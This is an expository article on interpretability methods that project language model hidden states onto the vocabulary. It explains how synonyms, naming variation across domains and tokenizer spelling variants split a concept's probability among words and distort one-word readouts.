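# How synonyms and levels of word meaning distort vocabulary readouts of language model internals

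## Reading a model's hidden states as words

A language model computes with long lists of numbers and turns them into words only at its last step. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such models, often apply that step early. They convert numbers from the middle of the computation into a score for every word the model could output, then read the highest-scoring words. This kind of method, called vocabulary projection, takes little compute and needs no labelled data. Its results are easy to trust because they look like plain English.

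Suppose a model that reads images receives a photograph of a man walking a dog, and a researcher projects the hidden state for a spot on the man's coat onto the model's vocabulary. The most probable words are "dog" at 12%, "man" at 9%, "person" at 8%, "guy" at 5% and "human" at 4%. Anyone who looks only at the top word will conclude that the model represents a dog at that spot. But the four words for a person add up to 26%, and when the researcher asks the model what is there, it answers "a man". The model represents a person, and "dog" ranks first only because the probability for a person is split among several words.

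### Tokens, hidden states and logits

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a spelling variant. In Qwen3-VL, a family of image-reading models, "bicycle" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it splits into "b" and "icycle" (Huang and Wang, 2026, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*).

The model replaces each input token with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token position at one layer. Each layer computes an update, drawing on other positions as well, and adds it to what is already there:

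$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's contribution. At the first layer, the state holds little more than the identity of the current token. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the prediction of the next token follows directly from the state at the last layer.

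That final reading takes two operations. The model first normalises the last state $h_L$, which brings it to a standard scale, and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, so the multiplication yields one score per token, the logit:

$$z_w = u_w^\top \,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

A logit is the inner product of the hidden state and the token's row, so it is large when the two point the same way. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

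$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. In the made-up case, "dog" is 1.5 times as probable as "person" because its logit is about 0.4 higher. A difference of 5 would have made it about 148 times as probable.

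### Three lenses

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the vector to come from the last layer. The logit lens, which dates from 2020 and from work on the model GPT-2, simply puts an intermediate state in the place of the final one:

$$\text{logit lens:}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the final state equals $h_\ell$ plus the updates of all later layers, and that the logit lens sets those updates to zero. This works tolerably when the later layers only refine what is already there, but badly when their updates have a large average or when the model encodes the same feature along different directions at different depths. On a sample passage, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

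Their tuned lens adds a correction for each of these two faults:

$$\text{tuned lens:}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the directions used at layer $\ell$ to those used at the final layer. Belrose and colleagues trained one such pair per layer, without changing the model, so that the resulting probabilities came as close as possible to the model's final ones. This also reduced a bias in the logit lens, which, averaged over a body of text, gave some tokens systematically more probability than the final layer did. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the discrepancy was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The bias matters when comparing words because a lens that overrates "dog" everywhere will overrate it even when the text is about a man's coat.

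Training a lens to match the model's final output can hide the intermediate steps a researcher wants to see. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". The model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red", and a researcher who inspects the middle layers is looking for "Mars". But training rewards the lens for showing "red". Gurnee and colleagues report that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. They found it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps.

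Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects for the change of directions between layers without training on the model's predictions. It starts from a derivative. Nudge the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly, and the final-layer states at that position and at later positions $t'$ will shift; the Jacobian matrix records by how much and in which directions. On a single prompt this mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to call for, so Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

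$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{J-lens:}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but in earlier layers only the J-lens still gives readable content. In roughly the first third of the model, even the J-lens gives mostly noise.

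One can also run the map backwards. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) describes the J-lens as giving each token $w$ its own direction at layer $\ell$, $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$. Pushing the hidden state along this direction raises the model's tendency to produce $w$, immediately or later, faster than an equal push in any other direction. Reading a state then means measuring how far it already points along each token's direction.

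The three lenses differ in what they do to the hidden state before applying the same unembedding matrix. That matrix has separate rows for "man", "person" and "guy", but no single row for the concept of a person, whichever word is used. A better map between layers can make each word's score more faithful, but it cannot merge them into one score for the concept.

### Applying the projection to visual tokens

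A model that reads images usually consists of a language model with a vision encoder in front of it. The encoder turns small patches of the picture into vectors, and a connecting module maps these into the language model's input space. As Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) describe in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, the language model receives the resulting visual tokens and the text tokens as one sequence and processes both with the same layers. A visual token's hidden state therefore has the same length as a text token's, and the same unembedding matrix applies to it. To see where a model represents a cat, a researcher computes the probability of "cat" at every visual token and overlays the values on the picture as a map.

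The model outputs no word at an image position, and ordinary training rewards correct predictions only at text positions. Training therefore doesn't directly shape the vocabulary scores at a visual token as predictions, and whether they carry information about the patch has to be tested. They often do, after some adjustment. Huang and Wang found that when hidden states are averaged over image positions and projected onto the vocabulary, "photo", "image" and a pair of asterisks tend to rank near the top for almost any picture. They subtract the mean state of a set of ordinary photographs before projecting, which tends to move the object's name up the ranking.

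The order of the image and question in the prompt also affects the readout. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that each position in these language models can draw only on earlier ones, so when the image comes first, the scores at its visual tokens depend on the image alone. A LessWrong post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, describes tests with the question first. The author applied the J-lens to the roughly 576 image positions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and ranked particular words among 32,000 tokens. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. Absent objects that the question did not mention had a median rank of 430, but a lamp that was named in the question and absent from the picture ranked 111. Mentioning a word in the question seems to raise its rank at the image positions, though much less than the object's presence does. The tests covered only one model and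 39 core images, and a plain logit lens separated present from absent objects just as well.

### Four ways to report a readout

A projection gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands or more. Researchers differ in what they report in place of the full list, and their choice affects how much other words can interfere with the result for the word of interest.

The most familiar format is the top-k list, the k tokens with the highest scores. It suits exploration because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. When the answer is known, the list can also serve as a test, which is passed if the target appears in the top ten. Studies differ in what they count as the target. Banayeeanzade and colleagues count a success if the list contains any surface form of the target, meaning any written form that can express the concept. For pictures, this has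 to happen at only one of the object's visual tokens. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) checks whether the first token of any spelling of the object's name is in the top ten.

A second option is the rank of a word chosen beforehand, as in the LLaVA test. *Encoded but Unused* defines it as one plus the number of tokens with a higher score:

$$\mathrm{rank}(w) = 1 + \big|\{v : z_v > z_w\}\big|$$

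In the made-up case, "person" has rank 3 because "man" and "dog" rank above it. The formula lowers the rank of "person" equally for each.

Others report the word's probability. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) uses the highest probability of an object's name at any visual token as the model's confidence that the image contains that object. The test uses COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, and keeps only the categories whose names are single tokens (56 of 80 for the Qwen3 models).

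The last option is to use a word's raw score, before softmax and without comparing it to the rest of the vocabulary. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares only the raw scores for "dog" and "grass" at each patch and labels the patch with the higher-scoring word. *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) applies a J-lens to a model that processes sound and measures the cosine between the mapped state and the output vector for "dog", which is how closely their directions match. It tests whether recordings of dogs score higher than other recordings.

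Softmax keeps the order of the scores and the normalisation rescales all tokens together, so a token's place in a J-lens list depends only on the inner products of the state with the tokens' directions, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows. The raw score of "person" doesn't depend on the score of "man", but its rank and probability can both fall when "man" scores high. This can be a problem for a concept with several names, because each name can lower the rank and probability of the others.

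### Synonymy, lexical granularity and the one-word assumption

Two properties of language could produce that trouble, and they are easy to confuse. The first is synonymy, where several surface forms express the same concept in a given context. For example, Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag, asked which country it represents, and used a J-lens to read the state just before the answer. "Canada" with a leading space ranked first, and "Canada" without one ranked second. The country's Chinese name was third, lower-case "canada" was fourth, and two versions of "Canadian" were seventh and eighth. Six of the top ten entries therefore named the same country, if the adjective counts as a name. Differences in capitalization, spacing and language can give even a concept with one ordinary name several surface forms.

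Lexical granularity is how finely a language divides a domain into words, and at which levels of generality. "Person", "woman" and "chef" can all describe the same figure in a photograph, but they are not synonyms. Every chef is a person, though most people are not chefs, so a readout of "chef" gives information that "person" does not.

Word lists made for checking image descriptions tend to mix synonyms with more specific words. The list in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) gives sixteen other forms for "person", including "guy", "child" and "pedestrian", but only "puppy" and "canine" for "dog", apart from regular plurals. The dictionary in *HII-DPO* (2026) lists "chef", "baker" and "sister" under "person", and also "beagle", "dachshund" and "collie" under "dog". Both lists are reasonable for deciding whether a caption mentions a person or a dog. They give different numbers of names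 for a dog because only one includes breeds, so a claim that a concept has "one name" always depends on the level of generality.

Much work with vocabulary projections uses a single word to represent each concept. The researcher picks the concept's usual name, scores that token, and treats the score as the strength of the concept in the hidden state. Huang and Wang begin this way, measuring how accessible a concept is by the rank of its name, and then argue that a concept spreads over several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of the J-lens, whose basic form has directions only for concepts that correspond to single tokens.

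How strong the assumption must be depends on the comparison. Testing whether recordings of dogs score higher on "dog" than other recordings do requires only that the score rise when a dog is audible. Other names for dogs may reduce the test's sensitivity, but they do so in every recording. Comparing "dog" with "person" requires the much stronger assumption that each word captures about the same share of what the model represents about its concept. Treating a low score as a sign of absence is riskier still, since the lens may not fit the layer or the name may span several tokens. The mistake about the man's coat is of the second kind because it compares the usual name of one concept with each of another concept's names separately.

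## Why people and roles have many names and many objects have few

At the man's coat, "person" got a lower probability than "dog" because it shared its probability with other names. Some concepts have more names than others, so this sharing lowers their probabilities by different amounts and distorts comparisons between them. Researchers measure how much concepts differ by showing many people the same object, asking each person what it is, and seeing how much the answers vary.

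### How many names people give to one object

In *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020) present ManyNames, a dataset with about 36 answers for each of 25,000 objects in everyday photographs. They marked one object per photograph with a box and asked online workers for the first name that came to mind. In the first round, nine workers saw each object and could also report that it was partly hidden or that the box was unclear. The researchers used this round to filter out about 5,500 objects, then ran three more rounds on the rest. Nobody could take part in more than one round, so the answers for an object come from different people.

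Simply counting the names is misleading. An object that 34 workers call "dog" and two call "hound" has two names, and so does an object that splits the workers evenly. Silberer and colleagues therefore also report H, a measure that psychologists have used for naming pictures since 1980:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of different names and $p_i$ is the share of answers that name $i$ received. H is the entropy of the answers in bits. It is 0 when everyone agrees and $\log_2 k$ when all $k$ names are equally common, so $2^H$ gives an effective number of names, the number of equally common names that would produce the same H. For one bird in ManyNames, 27 workers answered "bird" and 8 "duck", which gives an H of 0.78 and 1.7 effective names. A man's outfit received 13 answers of "suit", 12 of "jacket" and 4 of "tuxedo", which gives an H of 1.44 and 2.7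 effective names.

| Domain | Names per object | Share of top name | Mean H | Effective names ($2^H$) | Names after checking | Top name after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 59.0% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 65.1% |
| Clothing | 3.2 | 70.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.7% |
| Home | 3.1 | 72.6% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 81.2% |
| Buildings | 3.0 | 74.7% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 82.7% |
| Food | 2.9 | 76.4% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 79.7% |
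| Vehicles | 2.4 | 76.6% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 78.9% |
| Animals and plants | 1.5 | 94.5% | 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 95.4% |

People have the most names and animals the fewest. The figures leave out names that only one worker gave, which were the noisiest. Including them raises the average from 2.9 names per object to 5.7.

Some of the remaining variety came from misunderstandings. A worker who sees a box around a jacket may name the man wearing it. Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*, had three more workers judge whether each name suited the object in the box and whether it named the same object as the most common answer. The last two columns of the table show the results after this check. The average number of names per object fell by one for people and by only 0.2 for animals and plants, but people still had two and a half times as many names as animals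 and plants. The current English version of the project's repository, amore-upf's *ManyNames*, again includes the one-off answers that passed a manual check and has about 31 answers per object.

The domain is only a rough guide to how many names a single object gets. For one photograph, 35 workers answered "bridge" and no other name came up twice. Visual Genome, the source of the pictures, also labels the object in another photograph as a bridge, but workers gave it seven names. The most common was "pier" with six answers, followed by "bridge", "railing" and "dock" with five each.

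The evidence for roles is thinner than the table suggests. Nearly all of the roughly 4,500 photographs in the people domain come from categories for men, women and children. Only 396 come from the category for athletes, and five from the category for professionals. Roles appear mainly as alternative names for people whom other workers call "woman" or "man", such as "skier" for a woman on skis. ManyNames therefore provides little evidence about how many names a role such as doctor has when the role itself is the concept of interest.

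### What kinds of names they are

Few of the alternatives behind the "2.8 effective names" are synonyms. Silberer and colleagues compared the answers for each object with its label in Visual Genome. They used WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and links each group to more general and more specific ones. Of the distinct names, 1.1% were synonyms of the label. Another 10.5% were more general, such as "clothing" for a jacket, and about 5% were more specific or belonged to a sister category, such as "raincoat". WordNet didn't contain 10.6% of the names. The remaining 72.2% were in WordNet but had none of these relations to the label.

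When each name is weighted by the number of workers who gave it, more general words make up 27.7% of answers, and names without a relation fall to 58.3%. Both the weighted and unweighted figures probably exaggerate how unrelated the names are. The comparison used unchecked answers, and a later check removed about 22% of the name-object pairings, mostly because the name belonged to something else in the picture. WordNet also doesn't link some loose synonyms, such as "robe" and "dress".

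Even so, much of the variation is real and has little to do with levels of generality. Silberer and colleagues found many cases of what they call cross-classification, where two categories overlap without either containing the other. The same object can be both "toast" and "dessert". Similarly, "woman" and "tourist" may both fit the same figure, but each gives information that the other does not. If a readout of a hidden state contains both words, the model may be representing two facts about the figure rather than splitting one concept's score between two words. A typical person in these photographs probably has fewer than 2.8 names if only strict synonyms are counted.

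### Why people attract more names than animals do

Mandarin speakers also vary more in how they name people than in how they name animals. In *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation*, He, Liao and colleagues (2023) collected about 20 Mandarin names for each of 1,319 ManyNames photographs. The mean H was 2.2 for people and 1.2 for animals and plants, or about 4.6 and 2.3 effective names. Clothing also had a mean of 2.2, and buildings had 2.3. These values can't be compared with the English ones, because He and colleagues chose photographs to balance low, medium and high variation and included names that only one speaker gave.

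A study by He and colleagues examined how familiarity affects naming. Familiarity could reduce variation if people settle on one conventional name for things they know well, or increase it if they develop more words for things they often talk about. The researchers estimated an object's familiarity from the frequency of its names in film subtitles. Across the dataset, a tenfold increase in frequency went with a drop of about 0.55 in H, the measure of naming variation, which supports the first possibility. But people were by far the most familiar domain, and the names for them varied more than those in any other domain once the statistical model held familiarity constant.

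He et al. conclude that both effects exist, at different levels. Speakers converge on "dog" for a particular dog, and 21 of 23 gave that name to the one in the paper's example. But for people as a domain, the language has developed many words for age, gender, role and profession, which gives speakers more ways to differ.

Vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation. In samples of 136 photographs each, speakers used 284 different names for people and 192 for animals and plants, which fits that explanation. But they used 414 for household objects, whose mean H was only 1.7. Household objects include lamps, forks and beds, so the domain needs many words even if everyone agrees on what to call a lamp. H rises when several words fit the same thing, and the categories for people seem to overlap unusually often. For example, the same person can be a woman, a mother, a lawyer and a tourist.

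Having several words for one thing is also useful. Gualdoni and Boleda (2024), in *Why do objects have many names?*, analysed a game in which a speaker described one of three colour chips for a partner to pick out. "Purple" is enough when the other chips are green, but when one of them is also purple, the speaker may need "magenta". English speakers chose more precise words when the chips were more alike. Gualdoni and Boleda conclude that the best vocabularies let speakers choose among words of different precision for the same thing. They mention "person" and "skier" as a parallel, but their evidence covers only colours. The Mandarin part, which had just 29 repeated chips, showed no effect.

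### Words on a list and words that fit one object

Lists of words that count as mentions of an object show a similar imbalance. One list, made for an image-captioning system, covers the 80 categories of COCO. It has 413 words, chosen by hand from the 200 closest to each category in a space of word vectors. "Person" has 62 entries, including a misspelling of "soldier" and two plurals. Among them are "girl", "guy", "bride", "politician" and "trespasser". "Truck" has five entries (truck, pickup, lorry, hauler and firetruck) and "bus" has four (bus, minibus, schoolbus and trolley). "Elephant" and "umbrella" have one entry each, the word itself.

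The length of such a list is a poor measure of how badly a one-word readout will underrate the concept. The entry for "bird" has 59 words, almost as many as "person", although animals are the domain where speakers in ManyNames agree most. Most of the 59 are kinds of bird, and only a few fit any one bird, because a flamingo is not also an owl. The words for a person exclude each other much less often, since a mother can also be a doctor, a driver and a shopper. The underrating depends on how many of the words fit the thing in question and how evenly the model spreads its scores over them, and the list has no information about how the scores are spread.

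### Spelling variants in the vocabulary

So far "name" has meant a word, but a vocabulary projection scores tokens, and many words have more than one version as a token. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so the same word becomes one token with a space before it and another without. The word can also be in lower case, with an initial capital or in all capitals, which makes six possible forms in total.

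Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted these forms in cl100k, a vocabulary OpenAI released in 2022. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole. These words average 4.2 forms each, and 771 have all six. In addition, 5,178 words are a single token in one form and two or more tokens in another, as "bicycle" is in Qwen3-VL.

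If plurals count as well, such near duplicates make up 35% of the vocabulary of Llama 1 and 2, 43% of GPT-4's and 46% of Claude 2.1's, according to *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024).

The number of near-duplicate entries in a vocabulary depends on the language. In vocabularies trained by Land and Meister, 37% of English entries differed from another entry only in capitalization, compared with 2% of Arabic entries, as expected for a script without capitals. Entries that differed from another only by a space made up 25% of the English vocabulary and 39% of the Korean. A multilingual vocabulary also contains translations. When Land and Meister trained a tokenizer on equal amounts of English and Korean text, it learned about 21,500 entries in Latin letters and 40,600 in Korean script. The English and Korean words for a person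 can't share an entry, so a model that represents a person may spread its scores over both, much as Qwen3-VL ranked the Chinese name for Canada just below the English one.

Spelling variants are closer to being synonyms than "woman" and "tourist" are, but they are not perfectly interchangeable. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with small language models. They first gave every token an artificial twin and chose between the two at random in the training text. The model learned similar vectors for the twins, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, compared with only about 0.4 for natural pairs such as "now" and "Now". Merging the natural variants into one token made the model worse by about as much as removing 5 to 10% of its training data, so the differences evidently carry information. For example, "he" after a space is usually a pronoun, but without a space it may be the end of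 "breathe".

These variants lower the score of any single token, but they don't by themselves put "person" at a disadvantage to "dog", because both words have them. If every name has four forms, a concept with one name has four tokens and a concept with three names has twelve, so the ratio is still one to three. The comparison changes only if some names have more forms than others. That may well happen between a common word and a rare one, since rare words are less likely to be whole tokens.

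### From human answers to a model's scores

The naming data record how people name things, so they are only a proxy for what a model does. H measures disagreement among speakers who each give one name. A language model learns from the writing of many speakers and might reproduce the variation in their names, but it might also mostly use one name.

In their second study, Silberer and colleagues compared the workers' names with those from Bottom-Up, a 2018 object detector that chooses one name per object. For people, the workers' most common name made up 59.6% of the workers' answers and 70.1% of the detector's. For vehicles, it made up 76.5% of the workers' answers and 68.1% of the detector's. The detector often chose an alternative vehicle name, such as "plane" for "airplane". The clear difference between the two domains in the workers' naming almost disappeared in the detector's.

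Language models that read images don't match human naming closely either. Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024), in *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs*, gave three such models from 2023 the workers' task for 300 ManyNames objects from each domain and drew ten names per object from each model. On a scale where 1 means that model and workers used the same names equally often, the best model, LLaVA 1.5, scored about 0.5. All three did worst on people and clothing, partly because they confused the two. These include the domain where human names vary most, so human variation is least reliable as a guide to the models there. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, found a closer resemblance in two later models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D. Like people, both prefer names at the middle level of generality,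 such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "beagle".

The tests of Bottom-Up and of the three language models examined the names the models output. A hidden state may give several words high scores at once even if the model always outputs the same one. The human data are a reason to expect readouts for people to spread over more words than readouts for animals, but the size of that difference has to be measured from the model's own scores.

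## How shared meaning divides a concept's score among its words

Suppose a model gives words for people a total probability of 0.60 at the man's coat. Because those words share the total, "person" may receive only a small part of it. It is harder to tell whether the total divides this way in a hidden state, because the best evidence comes from models' final predictions.

### The arithmetic of an even split

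The probability of one name $w$ for a concept $c$ is the concept's total times that name's share:

$$p_w = P_c \, s_w$$

If the concept has $n$ names and the total splits evenly, each share is $1/n$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln p_w = \ln P_c - \ln n$$

Each name's log-probability is therefore $\ln n$ below the concept's. The loss is 0.69 for two names, 1.39 for four and 2.48 for twelve.

Suppose that twelve words fit the man in the coat, among them "man", "person", "guy", "human", "adult" and "pedestrian". If they split the total of 0.60 evenly, each gets 0.05. "Dog" has 0.10, and the remaining 0.30 is spread over thousands of other tokens with less than 0.05 apiece. "Dog" now ranks first, although the words for the man together have six times its probability. Seven words would be enough to put "dog" first, since each would get about 0.086.

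Someone who reads the top ten will see "dog" followed by nine words for people, and is unlikely to conclude that the model missed the man. But a script that checks only the word "person" will record a miss if it requires first place or a probability of at least 0.10. A top-ten test can also fail, because only nine of the twelve tied words fit below "dog", so "person" has a one in four chance of being left out. A concept with a single name and the same total probability of 0.60 would pass all three tests.

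Real splits are rarely even. A name with share $s_w$ loses $\ln(1/s_w)$, which is small for a dominant name and large for a rare one. In ManyNames, the top name's share is 59% for people and 94.5% for animals and plants, which would mean losses of 0.53 and 0.06. If a model reproduced these shares, a person would need about 1.6 times the total probability of an animal for their top names to score equally. These losses are much smaller than that of a twelve-way split, but they assume that the researcher scores the top name in each case. A readout that always scores "person" can lose far more when the usual name is "woman" or "skier".

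### Why final predictions contain the split

Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so "dog" must already have a higher logit than "person". In the twelve-word example, the difference is 0.69.

At the last layer, training accounts for the difference. A language model learns to predict the next token, and its training loss is lowest when each token's probability equals the token's frequency in that context. If writers mention a person 60% of the time and use twelve words equally often, the best prediction for each word is 0.05. The logits then have to satisfy

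$$z_w = \ln P_c + \ln s_w + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every token. Training thus pushes the logit of each of the twelve names $\ln 12$ below that of a single-named concept with the same total. The model makes no mistake here. Its task is to predict a word, and each of the twelve words really is less likely.

Actual models only approximate these frequencies, so human naming shares are a loose guide to the final logits. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the Pythia models' predictions with the words people supplied when asked to continue a text. The two correlated, but even the best-matching model, a version of Pythia-2.8B, gave far too little probability to people's completions.

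### Surface form competition

The idea that names for one concept compete comes from research on multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a language model spreads its probability over all possible strings, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which isn't an option. A wrong option can then score higher than the right one.

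Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition and argue that it favours answers with fewer paraphrases. For the question of why a bar had closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The second answer is about as good an explanation, but it was some 55 times less probable.

Their remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its prior probability, meaning its probability after a short neutral phrase from the same kind of task:

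$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x$ is the full question and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a phrase such as "because" or "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information.

This correction should work when each name, such as "person", takes the same share of the probability for people in both contexts. The share then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so all twelve names get the same score, however rare some of them are. The correction fails if the context changes the shares, as a formal text might by favouring "individual" over "guy".

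The corrected score measures how much the context has raised a concept's probability, rather than how probable the concept is. Suppose the names for people go from a total probability of 0.06 in a neutral context to 0.60 at the coat, while "dog" goes from 0.02 to 0.10. Each name for a person scores 10 and "dog" scores 5, so the correction ranks the concepts correctly. But if the names for people already total 0.30 in the neutral context, as they might for photographs, each scores only 2 and "dog" ranks first again.

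Huang and Wang's subtraction of a mean state is a close counterpart to this correction for vocabulary projections. Apart from the effect of normalisation, it subtracts each word's average logit, which is much like dividing by a prior. It should therefore have the same weakness with words for people, because people appear in many ordinary photographs.

In tests on 13 datasets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the correction usually raised accuracy. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, where many correct answers are stock phrases.

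Better accuracy doesn't prove that the correction works by removing competition. Holtzman and colleagues tested this with COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses between two possible causes or effects. They reversed each item, using the two options as alternative contexts and having the model score the same sentence after each. Because the scored sentence is the same, other wordings can't take probability from one option and not the other. The two closing times had differed by 4 in log-probability, but after the reversal the sentence scored about −12 with either one as context.

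If competition caused most of the errors, plain probability should do clearly better on the reversed items than on the original ones. Averaged over the eight models, its accuracy rose only from 71.9% to 72.7%, and three models got worse. The corrected score reached 74.8% on the original items. These averages suggest that competition plays a smaller role than Holtzman and colleagues conclude. They consider it the main reason plain probability does worse than their corrected score. However, the reversed sentences are less natural, which may hide part of the benefit of removing competition.

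### When competition cannot change the winner

Two years later, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much competition could matter at most. For each answer choice $\ell$, they define $G_\ell$ as the set of all strings with the same meaning. The amount of competition is the probability that goes to the other members of these sets:

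$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \big( P(G_\ell) - P(\ell) \big)$$

Researchers can rarely compute this, because they would need a complete list of synonyms. But the total can't be larger than the probability that falls outside the answer choices. If $\ell_1$ is the most probable choice and $\ell_2$ the runner-up, competition therefore can't have changed the winner when

$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell) < P(\ell_1) - P(\ell_2)$$

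For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

With only two choices, the inequality reduces to $P(\ell_1) > \tfrac{1}{2}$. A readout that compares "dog" with "person" is safe from competition only if the winner has more than half of all the probability. At the man's coat, "dog" has 0.10 and "person" has 0.05, which leaves 0.85 for other words. The split may therefore have changed the result, but the bound doesn't show that it did, because the remaining 0.85 might belong to unrelated words.

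How often the bound holds depends heavily on the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave OPT 30B, a model trained only to predict the next token, exam questions from the MMLU collection, with eight solved examples in each prompt. The bound held for 2% of the questions when the prompt didn't list the possible answers, 49% when it did, and 89% when the listed answers had letters and the model replied with a letter. A vocabulary projection resembles the case without listed answers, because nothing in the input steers the model towards "person" rather than "man".

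The same experiments weaken the link between competition and wrong answers. Listing the choices in the prompt moved probability onto them in all six models, but only some models became more accurate. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were trained to follow instructions, improved a lot. OPT 30B and the smaller GPT-3 model, curie, did best when the choices had the least probability. Correcting for prior probability always helped when the prompt left out the choices, but it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models.

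These results give reason to doubt that a rise in accuracy means competition has fallen. They don't show that competition is harmless, because listing the choices also changes the task, and models trained only on ordinary text may handle the new format badly. The results also show that, as in the photograph example, the correction artificially lowers the score of an answer that suits many questions, because such an answer has a high prior.

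*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) deals with the division of scores among words by keeping the format and leading spaces of answers consistent, and does not correct the scores themselves. Consistent formatting should help with spelling variants, but it does not address synonyms such as "man" and "guy".

### Why intermediate states may behave differently

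Ordinary training doesn't compare a middle layer's vocabulary scores with word frequencies, so those scores need not drop by $\ln n$. The effect there depends instead on what the token directions have in common.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, provide a convenient way to describe this. They split the unembedding row of each token into parts that other tokens can share:

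$$u_w = \mu + \sum_i z_{w,i}\, d_i + r_w$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, each $d_i$ is a direction that can occur in many rows, $z_{w,i}$ is how much of $d_i$ the row of $w$ contains, and $r_w$ is the remainder. Suppose the rows for "man", "person" and "guy" contain equal amounts of one direction for people, and an intermediate state points mainly along it. All three words then get about the same high logit. Logits don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a fourth word for the same concept wouldn't lower the other three logits.

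In this case, if the state points more strongly towards people than towards dogs, all the names for a person rank above "dog", however many there are. But with twelve names, up to eleven may rank above "person", and after softmax each one has only a fraction of the total probability. A researcher who uses a rank or probability threshold can therefore still record a miss.

Adding up the probabilities of a concept's names works for final predictions, but here it would create the opposite error by overstating concepts with many names. If "dog" and the twelve names for a person all have the same logit, the sum makes the concept of a person look twelve times as strong as the concept of a dog.

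Real intermediate states probably fall between these two cases. At the last layer, a logit lens reading is the model's actual prediction, so the split should become more pronounced towards that layer. The J-lens averages over many contexts, so there is no reason to expect it to reproduce the word frequencies in any one of them. These are inferences from how the methods work. Measuring the split would require scores for all of a concept's names at each layer.

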